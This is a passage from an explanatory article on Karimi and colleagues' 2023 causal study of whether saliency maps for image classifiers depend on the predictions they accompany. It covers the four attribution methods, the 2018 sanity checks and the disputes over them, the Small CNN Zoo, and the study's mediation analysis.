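# Explanation and Prediction in Neural Networks: The Causal Study by Karimi, Muandet, Kornblith, Schölkopf and Kim (ICML 2023)

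## Why ask whether a saliency map depends on the prediction

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a neural network's output. Researchers and engineers use these maps to explain why an image classifier gave a particular answer. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) studied how much the maps depend on the predictions they accompany. They found that the relationship is far from ideal, and even further from ideal in more accurate networks. Been Kim, a co-author, wrote "There is not much" as a summary of the paper on a personal homepage.

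Amir-Hossein Karimi, Krikamol Muandet, Simon Kornblith, Bernhard Schölkopf and Kim wrote the paper. Karimi did most of the work as an intern at Google Research, where Kim was on the Brain team. The group posted a preprint in December 2022 and presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Honolulu in July 2023. Kim had helped invent SmoothGrad, one of the four methods the paper tests, but had also co-written the 2018 criticism of saliency maps that the paper extends.

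### Classifiers, weights and hyperparameters

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, ship and truck. The class with the highest score is its answer. The networks in this study have ten classes, and their last step turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one. Karimi and colleagues call these ten probabilities the prediction, Y, and the saliency map the explanation, E.

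The network turns pixels into scores through layers of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers by which it multiplies the inputs to each layer. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the scores fit the labels on a large set of example images, so whatever the network has learned is stored in its weights. A hyperparameter, H, is a setting fixed before training begins. Examples are the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment), and the dropout rate (the share of the network's units that training switches off at random at each step). Given the same training data and random seed, the hyperparameters determine the weights, and the weights determine the network's output for every image.

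Even a small network has thousands of weights, and a developer can learn almost nothing by reading them about why the network labelled a particular photograph "ship". With a saliency map, the developer can check whether the bright pixels fall on the hull or on the water. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also suggests a medical use, in which a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a network could see which part of the scan led to it.

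### Four ways to compute a map

The plain gradient is the oldest of the four methods. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes when only that pixel changes slightly. Pixels with large derivatives appear bright in the saliency map.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that much of the speckle is meaningless, because the derivatives change sharply between images that no human could tell apart. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes about fifty copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps.

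Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, addresses a different weakness. A pixel can matter a great deal and still have a derivative of zero, because the network's output has already levelled off. Their example is a network with a single input that computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline, normally an all-black image, to the real image, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel. On the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average is ½ and the input changed by 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. For images, the scores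 of all the pixels likewise add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) worked further inside the network, at the classifier's last convolutional layer. This layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each showing where some learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over it, adds the results and discards negative totals. This gives a blurry map of positive evidence for the class, with 14 by 14 cells in some of the networks they used.

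None of these inventors had a correct map to compare with. Smilkov and colleagues visually checked whether the highlights landed on the object and whether they moved when the class changed. Simonyan and colleagues, and later Selvaraju and colleagues, measured how well their maps locate the object. This is easier to score, but it doesn't show whether a map highlights what the network relied on, which may have been the background. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated a bad method from a bad network, so they argued from axioms instead.

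### The sanity checks of 2018

A saliency map that looks right may reflect only the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* using an edge detector, a classical filter that highlights sharp transitions in an image. It uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembles several kinds of saliency map. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted, and knows that the network predicted "bird", can easily assume that the outline is the reason for the prediction.

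Their main test replaced the weights with random numbers. They computed a map for a trained network, then re-initialized the weights in stages from the output end to the input end, recomputing the map after each stage. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 stages. After the last stage, nothing the network had learned is left, so a map that depends on the weights should look very different. In a second test, they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

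Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so those methods passed. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which are not among the later study's four methods, failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

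After the researchers randomized several blocks, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the bird's outline. The rank correlation between the old and new scores (1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated) stayed high when the researchers ignored the scores' signs, but dropped to zero almost at once when they kept them. This mixed result is due to the formula, which multiplies gradients by pixel values, so even random gradients leave a picture of the input in the map.

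Suppose a network has learned to recognize ships by the water around them. That mistake exists only in the weights, so if a method produces the same map for this network, a sound one and one with random weights, the map cannot reveal the mistake, however neatly it traces the ship. Adebayo and colleagues give a parallel case for the shuffled labels, in which diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random. If the map stays the same, it cannot have explained anything about the link between scan and diagnosis.

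*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, treats both checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

### Disputes over the test

The failures were also open to dispute. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that preceded the full study, had reported that random and trained networks give similar maps. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, traced the result for their method to two choices in the analysis. These were dropping the signs of the scores and counting black pixels, which Integrated Gradients always scores at zero when the baseline is black. Nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten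 digits, is black, and two lists of positive random numbers that share zeros in only half their places have a rank correlation above 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. When they dropped the signs but left out the black pixels, it levelled off near 0.4, about what one gets by multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. The full 2018 paper reports the correlation with and without signs, which revealed the split result.

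Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected more broadly that the outcome of the test depends on the task and the data. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight that digit. A random network of the same design may preserve enough of the image for its map to highlight the digit too. If the two maps agree for this reason, their agreement is not evidence against the method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

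To get around this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network has to use something that a random one would not single out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. In another, they set two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend on only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. Its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for the random network, and in the paired photographs they highlighted the half that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld show only example maps for two methods, but these are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never responds to the weights. The examples are less useful to someone with an ordinary photo classifier, where a map may be correct for both the trained and the random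 network and still not help to tell them apart. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a method independent of the network is useless for debugging, and they worry that a careful version of the test is too weak to rank the remaining methods.

A year later, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cast doubt on what passing these checks shows. It found that maps of pure noise score very well. The checks reward low similarity between the maps before and after randomization. The usual similarity measure depends partly on how much the two maps vary together within each patch, and two noise maps do not vary together at all. Gradient maps are noisy, so noise may explain part of their success. The paper also noted that randomizing only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass,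 the upper layers cannot either, so a faithful map must leave that patch dark both before and after randomization. Guided Backpropagation, the best-known method to fail the checks, did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients in Binder and colleagues' own test, which blurs parts of the image and checks whether the output changes as expected from the map.

Researchers still run the randomization test, with lower expectations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites its known shortcomings.

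### Two views of what a map should follow

The 2018 test has a further ambiguity that better similarity measures would not remove. Replacing the weights with random numbers changes both the network's inner workings and its predictions, so a change in the map could be due to either. Kim sums up the 2018 work by saying that saliency maps "have little to do with the model's prediction", but the researchers manipulated the weights. Karimi and colleagues look at the prediction directly. They call their study a more extensive, causal version of the 2018 checks, with 30,000 trained networks instead of one trained and one untrained network.

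Karimi and colleagues start from two views in the earlier literature. On the first, a saliency map is supposed to reveal the grounds for a prediction, so the two must be strongly correlated, and the map must change when the prediction changes significantly. On the second, a map should also reflect things besides the prediction, such as features of the individual image and the distribution of the data. The views are hardly opposed, since they cite the 2018 sanity checks in support of both. One of those checks, the shuffled-label test, requires a map to be sensitive to the relationship between images and labels in the training data, and not only to the model's output.

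The two views have different implications when the prediction stays the same but something else changes. If two networks trained on different data return the same probabilities for an image, only the second view gives a reason for their maps to differ. Karimi and colleagues judge the maps by the first view, holding that for a user who wants to understand the prediction, most of a hyperparameter's influence on the map should pass through the prediction.

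## How the study measures the effect of a training choice

Karimi and colleagues want to find out how much of a hyperparameter's influence on a saliency map passes through the prediction. They measure influence using causal inference, the branch of statistics used to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. In medicine, the treatment might be a drug and the outcome a patient's blood pressure. Here the treatment is a training choice, such as the optimizer, and the outcome is the prediction or the saliency map for one image.

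### Training, predicting and explaining

The study divides the process that leads to a saliency map into three stages. Training produces the weights, and predicting produces Y for an image. In the explaining stage, one of the four saliency methods computes the map E from the trained network, the image and the prediction Y.

In a causal graph, each quantity is a point and each influence is an arrow. Here, arrows run from the hyperparameters (H) to the prediction (Y), from H to the map (E), and from Y to E. A hyperparameter can therefore affect the map directly or by changing the prediction. The prediction matters because users normally ask for a map of the class that the network predicted. If a new optimizer changes the prediction from "ship" to "truck", the method differentiates the "truck" score instead of the "ship" score.

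The other route exists because all four methods compute their maps from the weights, and different weights can give the same output. For example, suppose one network computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes 2x₁. When both inputs equal 1, both networks return 2, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (2, 0). Karimi and colleagues later shuffle predictions among networks to separate the two routes.

Measuring how E depends on Y requires changing the image or the network, because the prediction Y can't be changed on its own. Hyperparameters are convenient to vary because they come before both Y and E in the graph and because developers choose them in practice. They also determine the trained network once the random seed is fixed. The seed is the number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers, so two training runs with the same seed draw the same ones. If the runs differ only in learning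 rate, the learning rate accounts for any difference between the resulting networks, apart from small rounding differences that parallel hardware can introduce.

### The effect of one setting on one image

Let Yₐ(x) be the prediction for image x from a network trained with setting a, and Y_b(x) the prediction from a network trained with setting b. The individual treatment effect (ITE) on the prediction is

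ITE(x) = Yₐ(x) − Y_b(x)

and the effect on the explanation has the same form, with E in place of Y. "Individual" refers to the single image, which takes the place of the single patient. A doctor can never observe both outcomes for one patient, who either took the drug or didn't. A developer can observe both, by training the network twice.

A network has many hyperparameters, though, and the effect of one may depend on the others. Write r for the values of all the remaining hyperparameters. The effect of changing one of them from b to a is then an average over those values:

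ITE(x) = average over r of [Yₐ,ᵣ(x) − Y_b,ᵣ(x)]

Suppose that there are only two hyperparameters, the learning rate and the optimizer. The optimizer is either stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to all weights, or Adam, which adapts the size of the step for each weight. Four networks might give these invented probabilities of "ship" for one photograph:

| Optimizer | High learning rate | Low learning rate | Average |
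|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| SGD | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

Switching from SGD to Adam adds 0.1 at the high learning rate and 0.6 at the low one, an average of 0.35. Subtracting the SGD average from the Adam average also gives 0.35, so researchers can compare a group of Adam networks with a group of SGD networks without matching each network to one that differs only in its optimizer. This works only if both groups contain the same mix of learning rates.

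### A distance in place of subtraction

Karimi and colleagues measure the size of each effect with a kernel distance instead of subtraction. Subtraction works for one probability, but a full prediction has ten, and a map of a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 scores, so subtraction would give a list of ten or 784 differences. The kernel distance gives one number for each effect, so the study can compare effects on predictions with effects on maps.

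A kernel is a function that takes two objects and returns their similarity. A common one is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²)

where ‖u − v‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of u and v. The kernel equals 1 when u and v are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ (gamma) sets how fast it falls. Mathematically, a kernel of this kind represents each object as a point in a space with many more dimensions, and the squared distance between two such points is k(u, u) + k(v, v) − 2k(u, v). For the RBF kernel this simplifies to 2 − 2k(u, v), which lies between 0 and 2.

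In a hypothetical example with three classes and γ = 1, one network returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and another returns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so they agree on the most likely class. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 0.06. The kernel is therefore exp(−0.06), or about 0.94, and the squared distance is about 0.12. If the second network instead returns (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the networks disagree on the most likely class. The squared differences then sum to 0.72, the kernel falls to about 0.49, and the squared distance rises to about 1.03.

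γ must be chosen carefully when the objects differ in size. For example, two maps with 784 scores between 0 and 1 might differ by only 0.1 at every pixel. Their squared differences add up to 7.84, so with a γ of 1 the squared distance is 1.999, almost the maximum, even though a viewer might find the maps hard to tell apart. With a γ of 0.01 it is about 0.15. Effects on E and Y are therefore comparable only if the kernel suits both.

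### The model zoo

Training thousands of networks for this purpose would have been expensive, but a suitable collection already existed. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, had trained about 120,000 small networks to see whether a network's weights reveal how accurate it is. They released them as the Small CNN Zoo. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, slides small filters across an image to detect patterns.)

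All the networks have the same design. Each has three convolutional layers with 16 filters per layer. The network averages the responses of each filter in the third layer over the whole image, and a final layer turns the 16 averages into ten class scores. The first convolutional layer has 160 weights and biases (a bias is a learned number that a layer adds to its result), the second and third have 2,320 each, and the final layer has 170, for a total of 4,970. This is a tiny number, since Unterthiner and colleagues estimated that a network needs about 200 times as many to exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one of their four datasets.

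CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. The other datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (items of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). Unterthiner and colleagues converted the colour images to greyscale so that one design would fit all four datasets.

Karimi and colleagues mention 30,000 networks in their main text, which a reader could take as the total, and 30,000 per dataset in their appendix. The appendix is right. Unterthiner and colleagues drew 30,000 combinations of settings for each dataset and discarded the few networks whose training broke down numerically, which left between 29,987 and 29,999 per dataset and 119,981 in all. For every network, they drew each setting independently at random:

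| Hyperparameter | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD, Adam or RMSProp |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 to 0.05 |
| L2 regularization (a penalty on large weights) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² |
| Dropout rate | 0 to 0.7 |
| Activation function (applied to each layer's results) | ReLU or hyperbolic tangent |
| Initializer (the recipe for the random starting weights) | Xavier normal, He normal, orthogonal, normal or truncated normal |
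| Variance of the starting weights | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| Share of the training images used | 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% |

Other choices were the same for every network. All biases started at zero, so the zoo contains no information about other starting values. Training always ran for 86 passes through the images, but Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues also released copies of the networks saved at eight earlier points, the first before any training.

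The random seed was also constant. In the notes that accompany the data, Unterthiner and colleagues list it as "always 42", and the training code from Google Research uses it both to set the starting weights and to shuffle the images. Karimi and colleagues can therefore treat the hyperparameters as determining the network, but their results come from a single seed. There is some evidence that the seed matters little. When Unterthiner and colleagues inspected another collection of networks, the gap between training and test accuracy varied about a hundred times less among networks that differed only in seed than among all the networks. However, two networks with the same gap could still have quite different saliency maps.

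The variance hyperparameter has no effect on about three fifths of the networks in the zoo. The Google Research code applies it only if the initializer is normal or truncated normal, and the other three initializers set their own spread. An average effect over the whole zoo therefore understates how much the variance matters in the networks that use it.

### Processing the maps

For each network and image in the comparison, the researchers compute a map with each method. They remove the negative scores before measuring distances between maps.

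In a plain gradient map, a negative score means that brightening the pixel would lower the score for the class. Once the negative scores are removed, a pixel that counts heavily against "ship" looks the same as one that makes no difference, so a difference between −0.8 in one network and 0 in another is measured as zero. The study can therefore miss some of a hyperparameter's influence on the map. This doesn't affect Grad-CAM maps, because the method already discards negative totals, but the other three methods produce signed scores. The treatment of signs also determined how Integrated Gradients performed in the 2018 randomization test.

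### Random settings as an experiment

Karimi and colleagues state two assumptions that a fair comparison between groups of networks requires. The first, exchangeability, means that if the SGD networks had been trained with Adam instead, they would on average have turned out like the networks that were trained with Adam. The second, no hidden confounding, means that no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of setting and the outcome.

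Both would be doubtful for networks gathered from the internet. Engineers who prefer Adam might also tend to use larger datasets or more dropout, and any of these habits could explain a difference between their maps and other people's. In the zoo, however, a random draw picked every setting. Each of the three optimizers has about 10,000 networks per dataset, and the average dropout rate in each group should be 0.35, give or take a few thousandths. The same balance holds for every other setting, including any the researchers overlook. Randomized drug trials use the same logic when they assign the drug by coin toss.

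Discarding the failed networks disturbs this balance, because some settings make training more likely to fail. The disturbance is negligible, since only 19 of the 120,000 networks were discarded.

### Accuracy buckets and the selection problem

Many networks in the zoo classify no better than random guessing. On three of the datasets, the most common accuracy is around 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten equally frequent classes. Unterthiner and colleagues report that even the best networks reach only 56% on greyscale CIFAR-10 and 78% on greyscale SVHN. Effects averaged over the whole collection would therefore be a poor guide to the effects on networks that people might deploy.

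Karimi and colleagues therefore sort the networks into eight buckets by test accuracy. To measure the effect of a setting, they compare the networks that have it with a control group from the same bucket, so that both groups have similar accuracy. Networks are easy to group by optimizer, but the learning rate comes from a continuous range. Almost no two networks share a value, so each group has to cover a range of rates.

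The accuracy buckets make the results more relevant but weaken the experiment. The hyperparameters were drawn at random, so they are independent of one another across the whole zoo. But because they affect accuracy, they can become dependent among networks selected for their accuracy.

For example, suppose that among the four networks in the earlier table, the one trained using SGD with a low learning rate does poorly and falls into a lower bucket, while the other three stay in the top one. In the top bucket, the Adam average is still 0.85, but the SGD average is now 0.7, the value for the one remaining SGD network. The apparent effect of the optimizer is therefore 0.15. The real effect is 0.1, measured at the high learning rate, where both optimizers are still present. The extra 0.05 comes from the learning rate, because the Adam group includes a low-rate network and the SGD group doesn't.

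Karimi and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their appendix and cite Berkson's paradox, which is best known from hospital data. Two diseases that are unrelated in the general population can be negatively correlated among hospital patients, because a patient who doesn't have the first disease must have been admitted for some other reason. Similarly, a network in the top bucket that has an unpromising optimizer probably has a favourable learning rate or initializer.

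This is a real concern for the zoo. On greyscale CIFAR-10, Unterthiner and colleagues found that networks trained with SGD perform much worse than those trained with Adam or RMSProp. They also predicted networks' accuracy from their hyperparameters and scored the results with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. R² was between 0.92 and 0.94 with all the hyperparameters together, but below 0.04 with the learning rate alone and about as low with any other single hyperparameter. Accuracy thus depends heavily on combinations of settings, so a bucket of equally accurate networks is likely to contain some combinations far more often than others. The resulting bias could make an effect look larger or smaller than it is, and may differ between predictions and maps.

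Sorting networks by accuracy also limits how much their predictions can differ. Two networks that each label 95% of the test images correctly can disagree on at most 10% of them. If changing the optimizer affects predictions mainly by making the network more or less accurate, comparing equally accurate networks leaves out most of that effect.

Retraining would avoid the selection problem. The researchers could change one setting of each network in a bucket, train it again from the same seed, and compare the two versions, whatever accuracy the new one reached. But testing even one alternative value for each of the eight hyperparameters would require training 240,000 new networks per dataset, or nearly a million in all. Karimi and colleagues say they did not retrain because it would take too much computation.

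Karimi and colleagues have also tried an alternative to retraining that requires less computation, a meta-model trained on the zoo to predict a network's output from its hyperparameters. A reliable meta-model could predict the effect of changing only one hyperparameter without training another network. The preliminary version is about 45% accurate, or about 80% for the top-performing networks. The higher figure may be partly because good networks mostly return the correct label, so the meta-model can do well by guessing that label. Even a 20% error rate could obscure the effect of a single hyperparameter. To replace retraining fully, a meta-model would also have to predict the saliency maps, which have hundreds of values each, while the network's output has ten.

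## What the networks showed: total, direct and indirect effects

Karimi and colleagues repeated their measurements with four kernels and found that the choice made little difference, so a badly scaled kernel is unlikely to explain the results. However, they removed the negative scores beforehand, so none of the four kernels could take them into account.

### Effects on predictions and effects on maps

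Across all the networks, the various types of hyperparameter affect predictions and maps to a similar degree. At this level, no training choice appears to change the maps without also changing the predictions.

This is only weak evidence that maps follow predictions. Many networks in the zoo learned almost nothing, and a setting that determines whether a network learns at all will change both its output and its maps. Average effects can also match when the effects on individual images do not. For example, a new optimizer might change the predictions for half of the images and the maps for the other half.

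Within the accuracy buckets, the effects on predictions cover a smaller range as accuracy rises, while the effects on explanations follow a different pattern. Accurate networks mostly give the same answer, which limits how far apart their predictions can be. With an RBF kernel and a γ of 1, if two networks both give the correct class a probability of at least 0.9, the squared distance between their predictions is at most about 0.04. If each is certain of a different class, it is about 1.73. Agreeing on the answer does not limit the distance between their explanation maps in this way.

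### The Identity explanation

Changing a hyperparameter affects both the prediction for an image and the map. The researchers correlated these two effects across images. The correlation is high if the images whose predictions are affected most are also the ones whose maps are affected most.

To give the correlations a reference point, Karimi and colleagues added an artificial case, the Identity explanation, which sets E equal to Y. It is useless as an explanation because a list of ten class probabilities doesn't show which pixels mattered. But it changes exactly when the prediction does and by the same amount, so the correlation between the two effects is 1.

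The real methods fall well short of this. The correlation is moderate for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and the highest values in the paper's appendix are around 0.5. At that level, a linear relationship with the effect on the prediction accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the effect on the map.

The correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects. If every map changed a tenth as much as the prediction, the correlation would still be 1. A value of 0.5 therefore means that the map often changes a lot when the prediction changes little, or the reverse, not that the map changes half as much as the prediction.

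### Shuffling the predictions

Changing the learning rate changes the network's weights, which affect both the prediction and the map, so even a high correlation between the two would not show that the prediction influences the map. The researchers therefore had to separate the hyperparameter's indirect effect on the map, which passes through the prediction, from its direct effect, which bypasses the prediction.

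The distinction is common in medicine. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discusses a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk directly, but it also lowers the risk indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis. A trial that only counts cases of thrombosis measures the total effect, in which the direct and indirect effects partly cancel.

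Karimi and colleagues separate the routes by shuffling:

1. Compute the correlation between the effects on predictions and the effects on maps.
2. Permute the predictions among the networks, so that each network receives a prediction that another one made.
3. Recompute every map, using the network's own weights but the prediction it received.
4. Compute the correlation again. The researchers attribute what is left to the direct effect.
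5. Subtract the second correlation from the first. The difference is their estimate of the indirect effect.

Suppose one network labels a photograph "ship" and another labels it "truck". If the shuffle gives the first network the second one's prediction, the saliency method computes the first network's map for "truck". The map still depends on the first network's weights, but the class no longer depends on how that network was trained. If the correlation is 0.5 before the shuffle and 0.2 after it, the estimated indirect effect is 0.3.

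The researchers call this an approximation of mediation analysis, the branch of causal inference that divides an effect among its routes. Pearl's work shows that in a linear system, where effects add up, the indirect effect equals the total effect minus the direct effect. This does not generally hold in a nonlinear system, because the size of the direct effect can depend on the value of the mediator, the variable in the middle of the indirect route.

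Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If the patient gets the drug but takes no aspirin, as before the treatment, nothing happens, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect, measured by giving the patient aspirin without the drug, is also zero. Yet the patient recovers when treated. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect would credit the whole recovery to the aspirin, even though the patient needed both the drug and the aspirin to recover.

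Weights and predictions interact in a similar way. Switching the target class from "ship" to "truck" may change one network's map a lot and another's very little, depending on the weights behind the two scores. Part of the hyperparameter's influence therefore comes from weights and predictions acting together, and subtraction counts that part as either direct or indirect.

The shuffle also differs from Pearl's method in the value it gives the mediator. Pearl's natural direct effect holds the mediator at the value it would have had for the same individual without the treatment. For a network trained with Adam, that value is the prediction the same network would have made if trained with SGD, but the shuffle uses a prediction from some other network. Getting the right prediction would have required the retraining that Karimi and colleagues had ruled out.

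### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM show a weaker relationship with the prediction than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The noise SmoothGrad adds may be part of the reason, because its map partly reflects how the network responds to noisy copies of the image as well as the original.

The result for Grad-CAM is more surprising, because in these small networks its map is closely related to the class score. The "ship" score is a weighted sum of the averages of the 16 grids in the last convolutional layer, plus a bias. The gradient of the score over each grid is proportional to that grid's weight, so Grad-CAM weights the grids in the same proportions as the score does. Before Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero, the cells of its map add up to the score minus the bias.

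However, the study defines the prediction as the ten probabilities, and these depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 5 and 3 give probabilities of about 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 12 and 10. If two networks produce these pairs of scores, with "ship" scoring higher in each, and the biases are zero, the cells of their "ship" maps add up to 5 and 12, although the predictions are identical. The 16 grids can also spread the same total over the image in many ways.

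Karimi and colleagues contrast this result with Grad-CAM's success in the 2018 sanity checks. The two results are compatible, since a method can pass those checks because its maps respond to the weights, even if the prediction hardly affects the maps. Grad-CAM also did not pass clearly on every measure. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using several similarity measures, including the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed.

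### Does the relationship weaken as networks improve?

In the published abstract, Karimi and colleagues report that the gap to the ideal case only increases in higher-performing models, the ones "likely to be deployed". This gap is how far a method's indirect effect falls short of the Identity explanation's. In the main text, they also report that the correlation between the two effects rises with accuracy for two of the methods, but this is the total correlation, before any shuffling.

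Invented numbers show how both statements can be true:

| | Middle bucket | High bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Total correlation | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Correlation after shuffling | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Indirect effect (the difference) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Indirect effect for Identity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap to Identity | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In this example, the total correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the correlation that remains after the shuffle rises faster, so the indirect effect shrinks and the gap widens. In such a case, maps and predictions change together more closely in the better networks, but mainly because both depend on the weights.

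A figure caption in the appendix is harder to reconcile with the text. It says the total correlation falls in the top 1% of networks. Both can hold only if the correlation rises through most of the buckets and drops in the last one, or if the pattern varies between datasets. The difference matters when applying the result to good networks. If the total correlation is still rising at the top, the main result depends entirely on the shuffle, the more approximate part of the analysis. If it falls there, the simpler measure is also evidence of a weaker relationship in the very best networks.

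A drop in the correlation among the most accurate networks could also come from the narrow range of the effects on their predictions. Suppose the effect on a map is always half the effect on the prediction, plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the effects on predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is 0.71. If that standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.32, although the maps depend on the predictions in the same way. The Identity explanation is unaffected because it contains no unrelated variation, so its correlation is 1 over any range. The gap between accurate networks and Identity can therefore widen without any change in how the networks' maps depend on their predictions. By the same reasoning, a correlation that rises while the range shrinks is more notable.

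The shuffle may have a similar bias. If a saliency method uses only the predicted class, a network's map changes only when the swapped-in prediction is a different class. When 95% of the networks in a bucket label an image correctly, at most about 10% of swaps change the class, so most recomputed maps are identical to the originals. The estimated indirect effect is then likely to be small, even if the method responds strongly to the class. The Identity explanation copies all ten probabilities, so it changes with almost every swap. Part of the widening gap could therefore come from good networks agreeing on the class.

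Both distortions should be strongest on MNIST, where accurate networks agree on nearly every digit. They should be weaker on greyscale CIFAR-10, where the best networks in the zoo reach only 56% accuracy and two of them could in principle disagree on 88% of the images.

The top bucket is also small. One percent of 30,000 networks is 300 per dataset, and the researchers divide these further by optimizer, learning rate and so on. Averages over small groups are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation too.

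### How the result changed between versions

The December 2022 version reported an "odd pattern" instead of a steady trend. The prediction influenced the map more in the lowest-performing networks than in mid-performing ones, and its influence decreased in the top-performing ones. That version called this the prediction's "direct influence" on the explanation, meaning the arrow from Y to E. In the final version, that arrow is part of the hyperparameter's indirect effect, so a reader who compares the two versions can easily mistake this influence for the hyperparameter's direct effect.

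The procedure also changed. In the first version, the researchers permuted the predictions but kept the maps fixed. Suppose a method ignores the predicted class, and its maps vary with the predictions only because both depend on the weights. Permuting the predictions destroys that correlation, as it would for a method that uses the class, so the researchers could not use the drop to tell the two kinds of method apart. Recomputing the maps is more informative because a map can change only if the method uses the class.

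The first version also had no Identity explanation, so it could compare buckets and methods only with one another, not with an ideal. The final version, dated May 2023, recomputes the maps, adds the Identity explanation as a reference and reports a gap that widens with accuracy. Since both the procedure and the basis for comparison changed, the new trend does not show that the old measurements were wrong. In both versions, the prediction has relatively little influence on the maps of the best networks.

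The older conclusion still appears on the page for XAI in Action, a workshop on explainable AI at the NeurIPS 2023 conference, where Karimi and colleagues presented the work as a poster. The workshop took place months after the ICML publication, but its page has the earlier abstract, which includes the odd pattern but not the ideal case.

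## Does influence that bypasses the prediction discredit a map?

Karimi and colleagues count influence that bypasses the prediction against a saliency map. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A map should explain the network's prediction.
2. Training choices should therefore affect the map mainly by changing the prediction.
3. In the networks they tested, much of the influence bypasses the prediction, especially when the networks are accurate.
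4. The map therefore partly explains something other than the prediction.

The measurements support only step 3. The conclusion also needs step 2, which holds for some pairs of networks and fails for others.

### Models that agree on one input

The models f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ each take two inputs. Both return 1 at the input (1, 1), but the gradient of f is (1, 0) and the gradient of g is (0, 1). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same two maps. Both maps are correct, because f depends only on x₁ and g depends only on x₂. For example, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output of f to 0 but leaves the output of g at 1.

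If a training choice decides whether a developer gets f or g, all of its influence on the map at (1, 1) bypasses the prediction. A method without that influence would give both models the same map, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

Suppose a network trained with Adam recognizes ships by their hulls, and one trained with SGD recognizes them by the water around them. Both give a photograph of a ship at sea a 90% probability of "ship". A developer needs different maps for these networks, because the SGD network is likely to fail on a ship in dry dock. The Identity explanation would be the same for both, because it copies the prediction.

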